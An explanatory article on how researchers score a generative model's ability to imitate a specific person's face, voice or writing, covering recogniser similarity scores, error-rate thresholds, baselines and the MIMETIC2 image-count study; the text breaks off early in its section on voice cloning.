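# Measuring how much a trained model can imitate a specific individual

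## What is measured and how resemblance is scored

A generative model is a program that produces new images, speech or text after training on a large collection of examples. Many such models can imitate a specific person, which here means producing new material that people would recognise as that person's face, voice or writing, whether or not the model copies anything from its training data. Examples include a photographic picture of the person's face, a sentence in their voice or a product review in their style. Researchers measure imitation by scoring how closely the output resembles genuine samples of the person. Most of their tools come from biometrics, the field that builds face and voice recognisers for phones and border gates.

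### Three questions about one person

Suppose a person named Mara has posted photographs, a podcast and some product reviews online. She might ask whether a model's developer trained it on her data, whether the model has stored anything about her, and whether it can imitate her. These questions can have different answers, although people often treat a yes to one as a yes to all.

A model can imitate someone whose data it was not trained on. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained VoiceBox, a model that reads text aloud in the voice heard in a short recording, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 speakers. They then deleted ten of those speakers' recordings from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. On a speaker recogniser, the original model's copies of the ten voices scored 0.708 for similarity to the real ones, and the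 retrained model's copies scored 0.687. Two genuine recordings of one speaker score 0.66 on average with the same recogniser.

A model can also fail to produce a good likeness of someone who appears often in its training data. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found that pictures of Cacee Cobb made by Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, score low for resemblance. Its training data contain 706 pictures of her, well above the number at which it begins to draw most celebrities recognisably. Only six of these show her alone, and the researchers suspect that the other people in the rest kept the model from linking her name to her face.

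Storage differs from both use and imitation. Suppose that Mara had posted nothing, and that a local newspaper had printed her birthplace and employer. A language model trained on that article might repeat both facts on request, without having trained on any of her own writing or being able to write like her. Storage does depend on use, since a model can only store an item it was trained on. But a model can train on an item and retain nothing recoverable, and it can state a correct fact about Mara by guessing from her name or town. Membership inference, a family of tests for whether an item was in the training data, therefore addresses whether her data was used but not whether a model can imitate her. A developer who deletes her recordings has dealt with use, and perhaps with storage, but on Kim and colleagues' evidence, the voice clone may work as well as before.

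### Three routes to an imitation

The amount of data needed to imitate a person depends on the method used to give the model information about them, and "amount of data" means something different for each method.

A model may have learned the person's name during pretraining, its initial training on a very large general collection. The user can then prompt it by name without supplying a picture, as Verma and colleagues did with prompts such as "A photorealistic close-up photograph of X". The relevant amount in this case is the number of training items that show the person and connect them with their name. That number is hard to establish. One of the collections used to train Stable Diffusion holds 2.3 billion captioned images, and on average only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a given person or art style contained it. Verma and colleagues therefore searched the captions for each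 name and ran a face recogniser over the results to discard the wrong faces. Their count assumes that every remaining picture is equally useful to the model, but Cobb's group photographs cast some doubt on this.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as one person's portraits or recordings. It changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that they encode information about the person whether or not pretraining included them. DreamBooth is a well-known fine-tuning method for images. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes an equivalent for text, in which the model is adapted separately for each author. The amount of data in this case is the size of the fine-tuning set, which needs to be considered together with the length of training because a developer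 can run the same twenty pictures through the model many times.

The user can also supply a sample when using the model, without changing its parameters. For voices, this is called zero-shot cloning. Kim and colleagues gave VoiceBox three seconds of speech. Gupta and Ishihara pasted three of an author's reviews, about 2,100 words, into a chatbot's prompt and asked for a fourth review on a new subject. They chose this method because an impostor with little skill or patience would use it. The amount of data is the length of the sample.

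These quantities do not convert into one another. VoiceBox needs only three seconds of Mara's speech because training on 50,000 hours of other people's speech has already taught it how voices vary, so the three-second figure depends at least as much on the model as on her. A limit on one quantity therefore does little to limit the others. Even if a developer capped the number of pretraining images of each named person, a user with photographs of Mara could still fine-tune the model on them.

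### From a sample to a score

Scoring works in much the same way on every route, and it begins with a recognition model that is separate from the model under test. A developer trains the recogniser on samples from thousands of people, labelled by identity, so that samples from the same person are placed close together and samples from different people far apart. For each new face, recording or text, the recogniser then outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in space; 192 numbers is a common size for voices. Verma and colleagues used the face recogniser InsightFace, Kim and colleagues used a voice recogniser built on the speech model WavLM, and Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR, which places texts by the same author near one another.

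The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is their cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b it is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b).

For example, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. If the second were (0.8, −0.6) instead, the similarity would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the two would be perpendicular. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Some researchers report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, so a lower number means a closer match.

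A single output proves little, so researchers generate many and average the scores. Verma and colleagues made 1,000 pictures of each celebrity, 200 from each of five prompts, and compared them with only the ten real pictures in the training data closest to them. A model can therefore score well by capturing any one version of a person. For example, the training photographs of Samuel L. Jackson show him at different ages, with and without hair and beard, while the model draws him only as bald and middle-aged. An average over all his photographs would have lowered the model's score. Using the closest pictures is sensible for judging whether a person is recognisable, though it gives higher scores than a comparison with every photograph would.

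Researchers interpret a resemblance score by comparing it with scores from real people. They collect many pairs of genuine samples, some from the same person and some from two different people, and plot the scores for each group. The same-person scores cluster around a higher value than the different-person scores. A decision threshold is a score between the two clusters, and the recogniser classifies two samples as coming from one person if their score is at or above it.

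Verma and colleagues found no overlap between same-person and different-person scores for their celebrities. The lowest same-person score was 0.56 and the highest different-person score was 0.36, so a threshold at the midpoint, 0.46, made no mistakes. This slightly overstates the recogniser's accuracy, because the scores were averages over each person's pictures, which the researchers had selected partly for their resemblance to each other. Scores for two random snapshots would separate less cleanly, and scores for writing separate even less cleanly than that. Gupta and Ishihara compared 2,144 pairs of product reviews by the same author with as many pairs by different authors, repeated this ten times with fresh pairs, and found that the two sets of scores overlapped every time.

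Where the humps overlap, every threshold makes errors, and a small invented example shows how they trade against each other. A researcher compares five pairs of Mara's genuine recordings and gets 0.84, 0.76, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.41. Five comparisons of Mara with strangers give 0.58, 0.46, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.08. With the threshold at 0.50, the recogniser wrongly rejects one genuine pair, the one at 0.41. That is a false non-match, and the false non-match rate is one in five, or 20%. It also wrongly accepts one stranger, the one at 0.58, which is a false match, and the false match rate is again 20%. Moving the line changes both counts:

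| Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected | False non-match rate | Strangers accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | 0% | 0.58, 0.46 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 20% | 0.58 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0.54, 0.41 | 40% | none | 0% |

Lowering the threshold accepts more recordings of strangers, while raising it rejects more of Mara's own. A voice clone of Mara that scores 0.55 would pass as her at a threshold of 0.50 but fail at 0.60.

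The equal error rate and the AUC summarise performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the point where both kinds of error are equally common, which is 20% here. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores above a randomly chosen different-person pair. Comparing each of the five genuine scores with each of the five stranger scores gives 25 comparisons. The three highest genuine scores are above all five stranger scores, 0.54 is above four of them and 0.41 is above three, so the genuine score is higher in 22 of the 25 comparisons and the AUC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect recogniser 1.0. LUAR reached an AUC of 0.961 on Gupta and Ishihara's reviews.

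Neither figure is enough for practical use, because the two errors have different consequences. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a recogniser's accuracy cannot be given as a single percentage, and that the standard report plots one error rate against the other. In practice the tester fixes the false match rate and reads off the resulting false non-match rate. NIST's default is now one false match in a million. Biometric Update reported that at this setting a mid-ranking system from Iris ID wrongly rejected about 1.1% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person. A threshold that suits a border gate may not suit a court deciding whether a likeness is recognisable.

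Two different people can look alike enough to pass even a strict threshold. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, set the threshold of leading face recognisers so that only one pair of strangers in 10,000 would pass, and then tested them on twins. Five of the best systems accepted more than 99% of identical-twin pairs as one person, and between 78% and 85% of same-sex fraternal pairs. A generated face that passes the threshold looks like Mara to the recogniser, but so would her sister's photograph. The score cannot show how the likeness came about, or whether anyone used Mara's pictures to make it.

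### Why a raw score needs two baselines

A similarity score between a model's output and a real person means little on its own. It needs two reference scores from the same recogniser, one comparing the person with themselves and one comparing the person with strangers, because different recognisers use different scales. In Kim and colleagues' voice tests, two genuine recordings of the same speaker score about 0.65. In Gupta and Ishihara's tests of writing, two reviews by different authors have an average similarity of 0.63, so a score of 0.65 is close to what a stranger would typically get.

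Some plain arithmetic puts the three numbers together:

relative resemblance = (score − stranger baseline) / (self baseline − stranger baseline).

The result is 0 when the imitation is no closer to the person than a stranger is, and 1 when it is as close as the person's own genuine samples are to each other. It helps in interpreting the scores but is not a standard metric, and none of the researchers named here reports it. Mara's genuine pairs average 0.644 and the strangers average 0.32, so her clone's score of 0.55 gives (0.55 − 0.32) / (0.644 − 0.32) = 0.71, about seven tenths of the way from the strangers' average to her own.

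By this calculation, models in published tests imitate voices much more closely than writing. Kim and colleagues took 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs from LibriSpeech, a collection of read-aloud books, and found average similarities of 0.66 and 0.09. Their model's clones of LibriSpeech speakers, none of whom was in its training data, scored 0.649, which gives 0.559 / 0.57, or 0.98. Gupta and Ishihara report distances, so the subtractions are reversed. Reviews by different authors were 0.371 apart on average, and reviews by the same author were 0.197 apart. The best of the six chatbots they tested in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, produced reviews 0.300 from the author's own, which gives 0.071 / 0.174, or about 0.41. Claude Opus came second at 0.377, slightly further from the author than another human reviewer would be, so its result is just below zero. Even the 0.41 overstates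 how well Gemini imitated the author, because it copied whole sentences from the samples in its prompt and the recogniser does not distinguish copied sentences from imitated ones.

The choice of baselines can change these figures considerably. Gupta and Ishihara selected the 100 most consistent authors in their collection, whose own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. With that as the self baseline, Gemini's 0.41 falls to about 0.30. The stricter figure is fairer because it compares the imitations with the people they were meant to imitate. Kim and colleagues' clones of ten deleted speakers scored 0.708, which becomes 1.08 against the LibriSpeech baselines, as if the clones resembled the speakers more than the speakers resembled themselves. Those baselines came from other people, so part of the excess over 1 may be meaningless. Part may also be real, because a clone can reproduce the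 effects of the microphone and room in the recording it imitates, while two genuine recordings may have been made on different days.

The stranger baseline depends on which strangers the researcher picks. Hanaoka and colleagues set their threshold on same-sex pairs, a harder test than random pairs because a man and a woman are easy to tell apart. Some recognisers also struggle to tell apart people from certain demographic groups. Verma and colleagues abandoned an earlier face recogniser, FaceNet, for this reason and because it gave those groups very different imitation scores. If Mara belongs to such a group, strangers already score high against her, and a raw score will exaggerate how well a model has captured her in particular.

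An average also doesn't show the spread. One pair of Mara's own recordings scored only 0.41, which the formula turns into 0.28, so this measure can place a real recording of Mara closer to a stranger than to Mara herself. When the two baselines are close together, the division also magnifies small differences. It is safer to report the raw score and both baselines, with their ranges, and to use the ratio only as a summary.

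Speech researchers have another way to build the person's own variation into the measure. They give a recogniser two kinds of pairs, genuine with genuine and genuine with synthetic, and test how well any threshold can separate them. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) explains that an equal error rate of 0% means the recogniser can always tell the clone from the person, and 50% means it does no better than chance. A higher rate therefore indicates a more convincing clone, although a lower rate is better when the recogniser itself is being evaluated.

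Carbonneau and colleagues checked this method on real speech, where they knew the right answer. When they split one speaker's recordings at random into two groups, seven recognisers gave about 50%, the correct result. When they compared different speakers, the rate was between 0% and 5%. Putting a speaker's short recordings in one group and the long ones in the other lowered the rate to between 30% and 39%, so the recognisers were partly sorting by length. Moderate background noise lowered it to between 15% and 38%. A simple filter that alters the balance of high and low tones, but leaves the speaker perfectly identifiable to a listener, took one recogniser from 50% to 1%. A clone can therefore score lower for being cleaner, noisier or shorter than the genuine recordings. Evaluators can easily correct for this by having the model speak the same sentences as the person and matching the tonal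 balance before scoring. With the balance corrected, that recogniser returned to 50%.

### Human judges

Imitation means being recognisable to people, so human judgement is the natural check on these measures. In a same-or-different test, a judge sees or hears two samples and decides whether they come from one person. The possible errors are false matches and false non-matches, so they can be counted in the same way for people as for software. In a rating test, the judge grades the resemblance on a scale, which records differences of degree that a yes-or-no answer would miss.

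Verma and colleagues asked 15 people to rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for their likeness to real photographs. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the recogniser's scores, where 1 would mean that both put the pictures in exactly the same order. The agreement can be much weaker for voices. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a collection in which 13 listeners had rated pairs of recordings from 1 to 6 for how similar the speakers sounded. They trained voice recognisers in 35 different ways and found almost no correlation (0.07) between how low a recogniser's equal error rate was and how well it agreed with the listeners. Two recognisers of the same design both had an error rate of 1.47%, but agreement with the listeners was 0.41 for one and 0.11 for the other.

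The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues counted only pairs of different speakers, because with same-speaker pairs included, a dummy scorer that gave every same-speaker pair a 1 and every other pair a 0 would reach a correlation of 0.715 with the listeners without measuring any degree of similarity. Half of Verma and colleagues' celebrities were below the image count at which imitation sets in and half were above it, so their 0.85 may be due in large part to how easy it is to tell failed portraits from successful ones. Recognisers are probably dependable for judging whether an imitation works at all, but the evidence from voices gives little reason to trust them, without a listening test, to judge which of two good imitations is closer.

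Recognisers disagree with listeners because they are trained to tell people apart, and any small, reliable difference helps them do that, including one that no listener would notice or care about. Chen and colleagues measured how many independent directions each recogniser used to separate speakers, and found that the more it used, the less it agreed with listeners (a correlation of −0.95). When they limited one recogniser to three numbers per voice, its agreement with listeners rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but its ability to tell speakers apart collapsed. Recognisers also leave out things that people may notice. Carbonneau and colleagues tried to predict features of a voice from its embedding, and found that the embedding represented pitch and tone colour well, but speaking rate and rhythm hardly at all.

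Human ratings also have faults. Kim and colleagues' 25 listeners gave the clones 4.4 to 4.5 out of 5 for similarity to the original recording, but gave other genuine recordings of the same speakers only 3.7 to 3.9. This may be because listeners were told to consider the voice along with background noise and acoustic conditions, which a clone can reproduce from its prompt. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that listeners who do not know the speaker find it hard to judge habits of rhythm and pronunciation. A voice recogniser can miss these habits too, so Mara's mother might immediately reject a clone that had passed both tests.

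## Faces: how many training images a model needs

An image generator can draw a person from their name alone only if its training data linked the name to the face often enough. The imitation threshold is the number of training images of a person at which a model begins to imitate them recognisably. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the celebrity study described earlier, estimates this threshold at a few hundred images for several versions of Stable Diffusion. The estimate is useful as an order of magnitude, but it is a poor predictor of how well a model can imitate any one person.

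### The definition and the ideal experiment

For a person j, the definition is

threshold(j) = the smallest k for which I(Mₖ(p)) = 1.

Mₖ is a model whose training data contain exactly k images of j, and p is a prompt that names j. I equals 1 if the pictures Mₖ generates from p show j recognisably, and 0 if they do not. To measure Mara's threshold directly, an experimenter would build datasets that differ only in how many pictures of her they contain, train a model from scratch on each, and find the number of pictures at which the models' portraits of her become recognisable.

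The experimenter could find the threshold by binary search. If 500 pictures are enough, the next model could be trained on 250, and the one after that on 125 or 375, depending on the result. Narrowing 100,000 possible counts to one would take about 17 training runs, provided that extra pictures never make the likeness worse. At roughly $600,000 for each training run of Stable Diffusion, finding the threshold for one person would cost about $10 million, which is also Verma and colleagues' estimate.

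A cheaper experiment would take several hundred well-photographed people, delete a random number of each person's pictures, and train a single model on what remains. That would give an average threshold for the group. The researchers did not train any model from scratch. Instead, they compared public figures, who appear in Stable Diffusion's training data anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of times. This comparison can substitute for the experiment if the people are otherwise alike.

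### How MIMETIC2 works

The method, MIMETIC2, starts with a set of 400 people chosen to cover a wide range of picture counts. The researchers assembled one set of celebrities, one of politicians, and two of artists whose styles the model might imitate.

Counting the training images that show each person takes the most work. The researchers search the training captions for the person's name and download up to 100,000 matching images. Many of these do not show the person, so the researchers also collect reference photographs to compare them with. They take the first hundred results from Google Images, have a program select a group of faces that closely resemble one another, and check the selection by eye because the program sometimes picks the wrong person. For Miguel Bezos, it chose only faces of Jeff Bezos. The researchers then use the face recogniser InsightFace to compare the reference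 photographs with each training image, and keep the image if a face in it scores above 0.46. If more than 100,000 captions match a name, they estimate the count by multiplying the number of matching captions by the share of sampled images that show the person.

They next generate 1,000 pictures of each person and score them against the ten most similar training photographs, as described earlier. Each person now has a count and a score. Finally, they sort the people by count and look for the place where the scores jump.

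An algorithm called PELT does this by considering ways of cutting the sorted list into segments and measuring how far the scores in each segment lie from that segment's average. It accepts a cut only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. Suppose six people have 40, 90, 210, 430, 800 and 2,000 pictures, and their scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.23. Without a cut, the average is 0.13 and the squared distances from it add up to 0.061. A cut after the third person gives averages of 0.03 and 0.23, and the sum falls to 0.001. The algorithm would therefore place the threshold between 210 and 430 pictures. If it finds several cuts, the researchers use the one at the lowest count.

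### The estimates and how they changed

The 2024 version of the study reported a single estimate for each set. For the 2025 version, Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation on 1,000 random subsets of the people or artists and averaged the results. They also added LDM, an older model trained on a smaller dataset. The table gives the 2024 figure first and the 2025 figure after the arrow.

| Model | Image-caption pairs in training data | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
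|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 364 → 399 | 234 → 284 | 112 → 304 | 198 → 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 → 371 | 234 → 302 | 112 → 302 | 198 → 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 → 617 | 369 → 385 | 185 → 330 | 241 → 292 |

Every revised figure is higher than the original, and the one for classical artists nearly tripled. Some passages of the 2025 paper still use the old numbers, so it gives both 234 and 284 for politicians.

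The paper also gives two different margins of error for celebrities with Stable Diffusion 1.1: 399 ± 3 in its summary of results and 399 ± 85 in its discussion. The smaller margin is the standard error of the average over 1,000 subsets (85 divided by the square root of 1,000 is about 3), so running more subsets would shrink it without revealing anything new about the model. The larger margin is more informative because it reflects how much the estimate depends on which celebrities are in the sample. Even this wider kind of margin is too narrow for some sets. The revised figure for classical artists is 304 ± 56, but the researchers' earlier estimate was 112, which is lower by more than three times that margin. Choices in the analysis can evidently change the estimate by more than the stated error.

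In an article for the research institute Ai2, Verma and colleagues wrote that the specific numbers "aren't very informative" and that the range stands out more. They were surprised that a few hundred images were enough. The range has changed little across the revision and across datasets of very different sizes. For celebrities, the threshold is 626 images for LDM and 617 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. As a share of the training data, those counts differ by a factor of 15, at about 1.6 and 0.1 images per million. A rule based on a person's share of the data would therefore transfer badly between models.

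The reasons for the smaller differences are less clear. The researchers attribute the higher thresholds of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. They tested this by running the method on all five models of the first series, which share an encoder, and found thresholds between 234 and 252 for politicians. But those five models were also trained on the same 2.3 billion images, so the test cannot separate the effect of the encoder from that of the data. These models are also several years old, and the study does not show that the larger generators of 2026 need as many pictures.

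### Whether there is a jump

PELT is designed to detect a sudden rise in the scores. If likeness improves gradually with each additional picture, PELT will still return a threshold, but the number of images it gives will depend on who is in the sample.

Verma and colleagues checked the estimate against the human ratings of 40 celebrities described earlier, counting a rating of at least 3 out of 5 as a successful likeness. For 33 of the 40 (82.5%), the likeness was successful and the picture count was above the threshold, or the likeness was unsuccessful and the count was below it. For art, a single expert judged 20 styles and agreed with the method on 95% of them. These results support a threshold in the hundreds, but they cannot distinguish 300 from 500, because only about 30 of the 400 celebrities have counts in that range and a sample of 40 would include very few of them.

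A fine-tuning experiment gives a closer view. The researchers took Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten people, mostly politicians, who became prominent after the collection of its training data. For each person they made datasets containing between 50 and 800 photographs, added unrelated images to bring the total to 10,000, and trained the model on each dataset once. The table gives the average scores for eight of the eleven dataset sizes:

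| Photographs of the person | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 500 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The researchers set the target at 0.26, the average score of politicians above the threshold in the original model. The fine-tuned model reached it with 250 photographs, close to the 234 found with MIMETIC2, and they concluded that their thresholds are accurate.

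The agreement depends heavily on the target. A target of 0.21 would have given 200 photographs, and a target of 0.31 would have given 500. The scores show no unusual jump at 250, and the largest rise is between 50 and 100. The smooth curve does not prove that likeness develops gradually, because it averages ten people whose scores could each jump suddenly at a different count. But then the ten people would have different thresholds, and 250 would not describe any particular person.

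The score of 0.26 is also low by the standards of face recognition. InsightFace counts two faces as the same person only if their similarity is at least 0.46. Its average similarity is about 0.65 for real photographs of one person and 0.05 for photographs of strangers from the same demographic group, so the measure of relative resemblance introduced earlier gives (0.26 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.35. The typical politician above the threshold is therefore about a third of the way from a stranger to a true match. Some pictures are certainly better than this average, and the human ratings suggest that people recognise many of them. The threshold is best understood as the point where a likeness starts to appear. The likeness keeps improving well beyond that point, and the best-known celebrities score about 0.5. The 2024 version of the study reported a second jump for celebrities in Stable Diffusion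 1.5, at 8,571 images.

If the rise is gradual, the makeup of the sample could also explain part of the gap between celebrities and politicians. In the celebrity set, 151 people have between 1,000 and 5,000 captions, compared with 65 in the politician set, and a sample with more heavily photographed people tends to produce a higher cut. The researchers attribute the gap to pictures that show a person alone. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians have about twice as many of these pictures as celebrities, which makes it easier for the model to connect the name with the face.

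### What the method assumes

Comparing different people can replace the ideal experiment only under certain assumptions. Verma and colleagues name three and report that all hold, but their tests are weaker than that conclusion suggests.

They assume that two people with the same number of pictures will get about the same score. To test this, they took all pairs of people whose counts differ by fewer than ten and averaged the differences in score, which came to 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. However, positive and negative differences cancel out in such an average. The actor Thandiwe Newton scores 0.26, while two celebrities with similar counts score 0.01 and 0.04. The difference from the first celebrity to Newton is +0.25 and from Newton to the second is −0.22, so the average is only 0.015 despite two large gaps. About 50 of the celebrities also have fewer than ten pictures,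 and nearly all of them score close to zero because the model was trained on so few images of them. They form more than 1,200 of the pairs, which pulls the average further towards zero. The average absolute difference near the threshold would be a better test.

Another assumption is that the score doesn't depend on anything else that varies with the number of images. Famous people may also have better-lit portraits or captions that name them more reliably, and such advantages could make the count look more important than it is. In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers chose the number of photographs themselves and the scores still rose with it, which is good evidence that more pictures cause a better likeness. It is weaker evidence for the exact threshold, because each person's photographs made up as much as 8% of the fine-tuning data, whereas a few hundred pictures are about one in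 ten million of the original 2.3 billion.

The method also assumes that every picture of a person is equally useful. To test this, the researchers drew 20 random samples of 400 photographs for each of five people and fine-tuned the model on each sample. The scores varied little between samples of the same person, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03. But large random samples from one pool contain a similar mix of good and bad photographs, so they should give similar results whether or not the pictures are equally useful. Comparing 400 solo portraits with 400 group photographs would test the assumption properly. The researchers' explanation for the lower threshold of politicians implies that the portraits would produce higher scores.

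The same experiment suggests that scores depend on the person as well as the number of photographs. With 400 photographs each, the five people's average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, a gap about three times the variation between samples of one person. Some faces may be easier for the model to learn, or some people's available photographs may be more useful.

### Why a group figure cannot protect one person

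Verma and colleagues state that their method can estimate a threshold for a domain, such as art styles, but not for a single artist such as Van Gogh. The same is true of faces. A threshold of 399 for celebrities means that, on average, people with fewer training images than that score much lower than people with more. If Mara appears in 150 captioned training images, she could still be an exception and score high.

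Newton is the study's clearest example of a counting error. The search found 172 images for "Thandiwe Newton", well below the threshold, yet Stable Diffusion drew her recognisably. She was long credited as Thandie Newton, and a search for that spelling found another 12,177 images, bringing the total to 12,349. The text encoder gives the two names almost the same representation, with a similarity of 0.96, so pictures captioned with one name helped the model respond to the other. Similarly, the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa has only 19 images under his full name but 15,850 under "Mossa".

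Most of the people who scored highly despite falling below the threshold had aliases that the image count missed, so the researchers do not consider them real exceptions to the rule. But the researchers looked for aliases only after seeing a surprising score, so they would not have noticed someone with an equally large undercount and a low score. The explanation is also of limited help to a developer who wants to use the threshold as a safeguard, because the developer would have undercounted Newton's images too.

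Dead links also left gaps in everyone's count. About 26% of the links to candidate images no longer worked when the researchers tried to download them, although many probably worked when the developers trained the models. The paper describes no correction for dead links in the counts of people near the threshold. If links died at the same rate for everyone, 399 surviving pictures would correspond to about 540 at the time of training.

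The search also misses pictures whose captions do not name the person. To estimate how many, the researchers ran the recogniser over 100,000 random training images and looked for ten very well-known people. It found Abraham Lincoln in 52 images, only one of which had his name in the caption. They considered the missing 0.051% negligible, but 0.051% of 2.3 billion images is about 1.2 million, compared with the 70,722 they had counted for him. Some of these may be false matches, and a picture without a name in its caption does little to teach a model which face goes with that name, so the omission probably has a modest effect on prompts by name. However, the threshold counts only pictures whose captions name the person, so a developer who removed all such pictures of Mara might leave many others in place.

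Errors in the opposite direction, where the model draws someone badly despite a high count, are harder to explain. Like Cacee Cobb, some of these people appear mostly in group photographs. Only 67 of Sofia Hellqvist's 1,296 pictures show her alone, and only 82 of Charli D'Amelio's 472. Group photographs account for about 20% of these cases, and the researchers found no common cause for the rest. These errors do little harm to privacy, but they confirm that a likeness depends on much besides the count.

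The study is also inconsistent about what a low image count implies. The 2025 paper suggests that a model cannot reproduce a person whose count is below the threshold, which would matter in legal claims. The Ai2 article by Verma and colleagues says more cautiously that claims of imitation are less likely to be true in such cases, and the evidence supports only this weaker claim.

### How the recogniser affects the scores of different groups

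MIMETIC2 uses a face recogniser both to count a person's pictures and to score the imitations. A recogniser that is poor at telling members of some group apart, as FaceNet was in the early experiments, can therefore distort the count and the scores.

Verma and colleagues compared eight recognisers on photographs of 60 celebrities, divided into six groups of ten by perceived gender and skin tone. Their charts label the results as false match and true match rates, but the numbers are average similarities between different people in a group (the stranger baseline described earlier) and between photographs of the same person (the self baseline).

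| Recogniser and group | Different people | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, white men | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet, Black women | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| InsightFace, white men | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| InsightFace, Black women | 0.08 | 0.60 |

FaceNet gives two random Black women in the sample a score of 0.36. Suppose a model's portraits of a white man and a Black woman each score 0.60. Relative to the baselines, the man's portraits are 0.59 of the way from a stranger to a true match, and the woman's are only 0.45. Judged by raw scores alone, the model would seem to imitate them equally well.

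InsightFace reduces this problem considerably. A score of 0.26 corresponds to a relative resemblance of 0.36 for white men and 0.35 for Black women, so raw scores are roughly comparable between these two groups. But the sample is small, and the stranger baseline for Black women is still more than twice that for white men. A single cut-off such as 0.46 may therefore accept more wrong faces for some people than for others, although the researchers found no such errors among their carefully selected reference photographs. Amazon's commercial recogniser did better than InsightFace on both measures, but the researchers preferred an openly available recogniser, which was also cheaper to run.

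### Fine-tuning and reference photographs

The threshold of a few hundred pictures applies only to what a model learns in pretraining, and fine-tuning can need far fewer. DreamBooth, which researchers from Google and Boston University introduced in 2022, fine-tunes an image generator on about three to five photographs of one subject. It links the photographs to a rare word that serves as the subject's name in prompts. It also trains the model on pictures of other subjects of the same kind, in this case people, so that the model does not start to draw everyone as this person. Training takes roughly a thousand steps, so the model processes each photograph hundreds of times.

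This repetition explains much of the difference between DreamBooth's handful of photographs and the 250 in Verma and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, and each figure is correct for its own procedure. Verma and colleagues trained their model on each photograph only once, among thousands of unrelated images, to reproduce the conditions of pretraining.

Many current image generators need no extra training to depict a specific person. The user supplies a reference photograph with the prompt and asks for the same person in a new setting. Because one photograph is enough, evaluators measure how well the model preserves the person's identity instead of how many images it needs. They usually compare the output with the reference photograph using a face recogniser, but this can give misleadingly high scores. A generator that pastes in the original face with the same angle and expression will score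 very well, even if it can't draw the person in any other way. Some generators also encode the reference photograph with a face recogniser and build the new picture around that embedding. If the evaluator uses the same recogniser, the test rewards the generator for reproducing the embedding it was given.

A fairer test of Mara's likeness would score the generated images against different photographs of her, ideally taken on another day, using a recogniser that was not used in the generator. It would also include generated images that vary her pose, lighting and age. Her own photographs vary in these ways too, so comparing them with one another gives the right self baseline.

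### When the training data are secret

MIMETIC2 works on Stable Diffusion because anyone can search the captions of its training data. Outsiders cannot do this for most leading image generators, so they cannot count the pictures of Mara in the training data. The number of pictures of her on the open web is a poor substitute, since a developer may have licensed private collections, removed duplicates or filtered out faces.

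The outsider can still measure imitation itself by prompting the model with Mara's name many times and scoring the results against photographs she provides. A model can produce the right age, gender and ethnicity from a name alone, so the outsider needs to compare these scores with those of strangers who resemble her in those traits. Prompts with similar invented names show how much resemblance a model can produce this way. If Mara's portraits score clearly higher than both comparisons, the model has very probably learned something about her face.

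A low score is harder to interpret. Commercial services often refuse to draw named people, or rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, so a low score may reflect the service's safeguards rather than the model's abilities. If a service looks up photographs on the web while preparing its answer, a good likeness may come from those photographs instead of the model's training. Testing the underlying model with these features switched off would solve both problems, but usually requires the developer's cooperation.

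## Voices: imitation from a few seconds of speech

A user can clone Mara's voice with a zero-shot system by supplying a short recording of her, called the reference, and the text she should appear to say. The system then reads the text aloud in her voice.

### How the reference steers the output

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, write the operation as

speech = F(text, reference; θ),

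where θ stands for the model's parameters. The text and the reference change with each request, while θ stays fixed. Some systems generate the speech piece by piece as a series of tokens, some generate a whole passage at once, usually by flow matching, and others combine the two methods.

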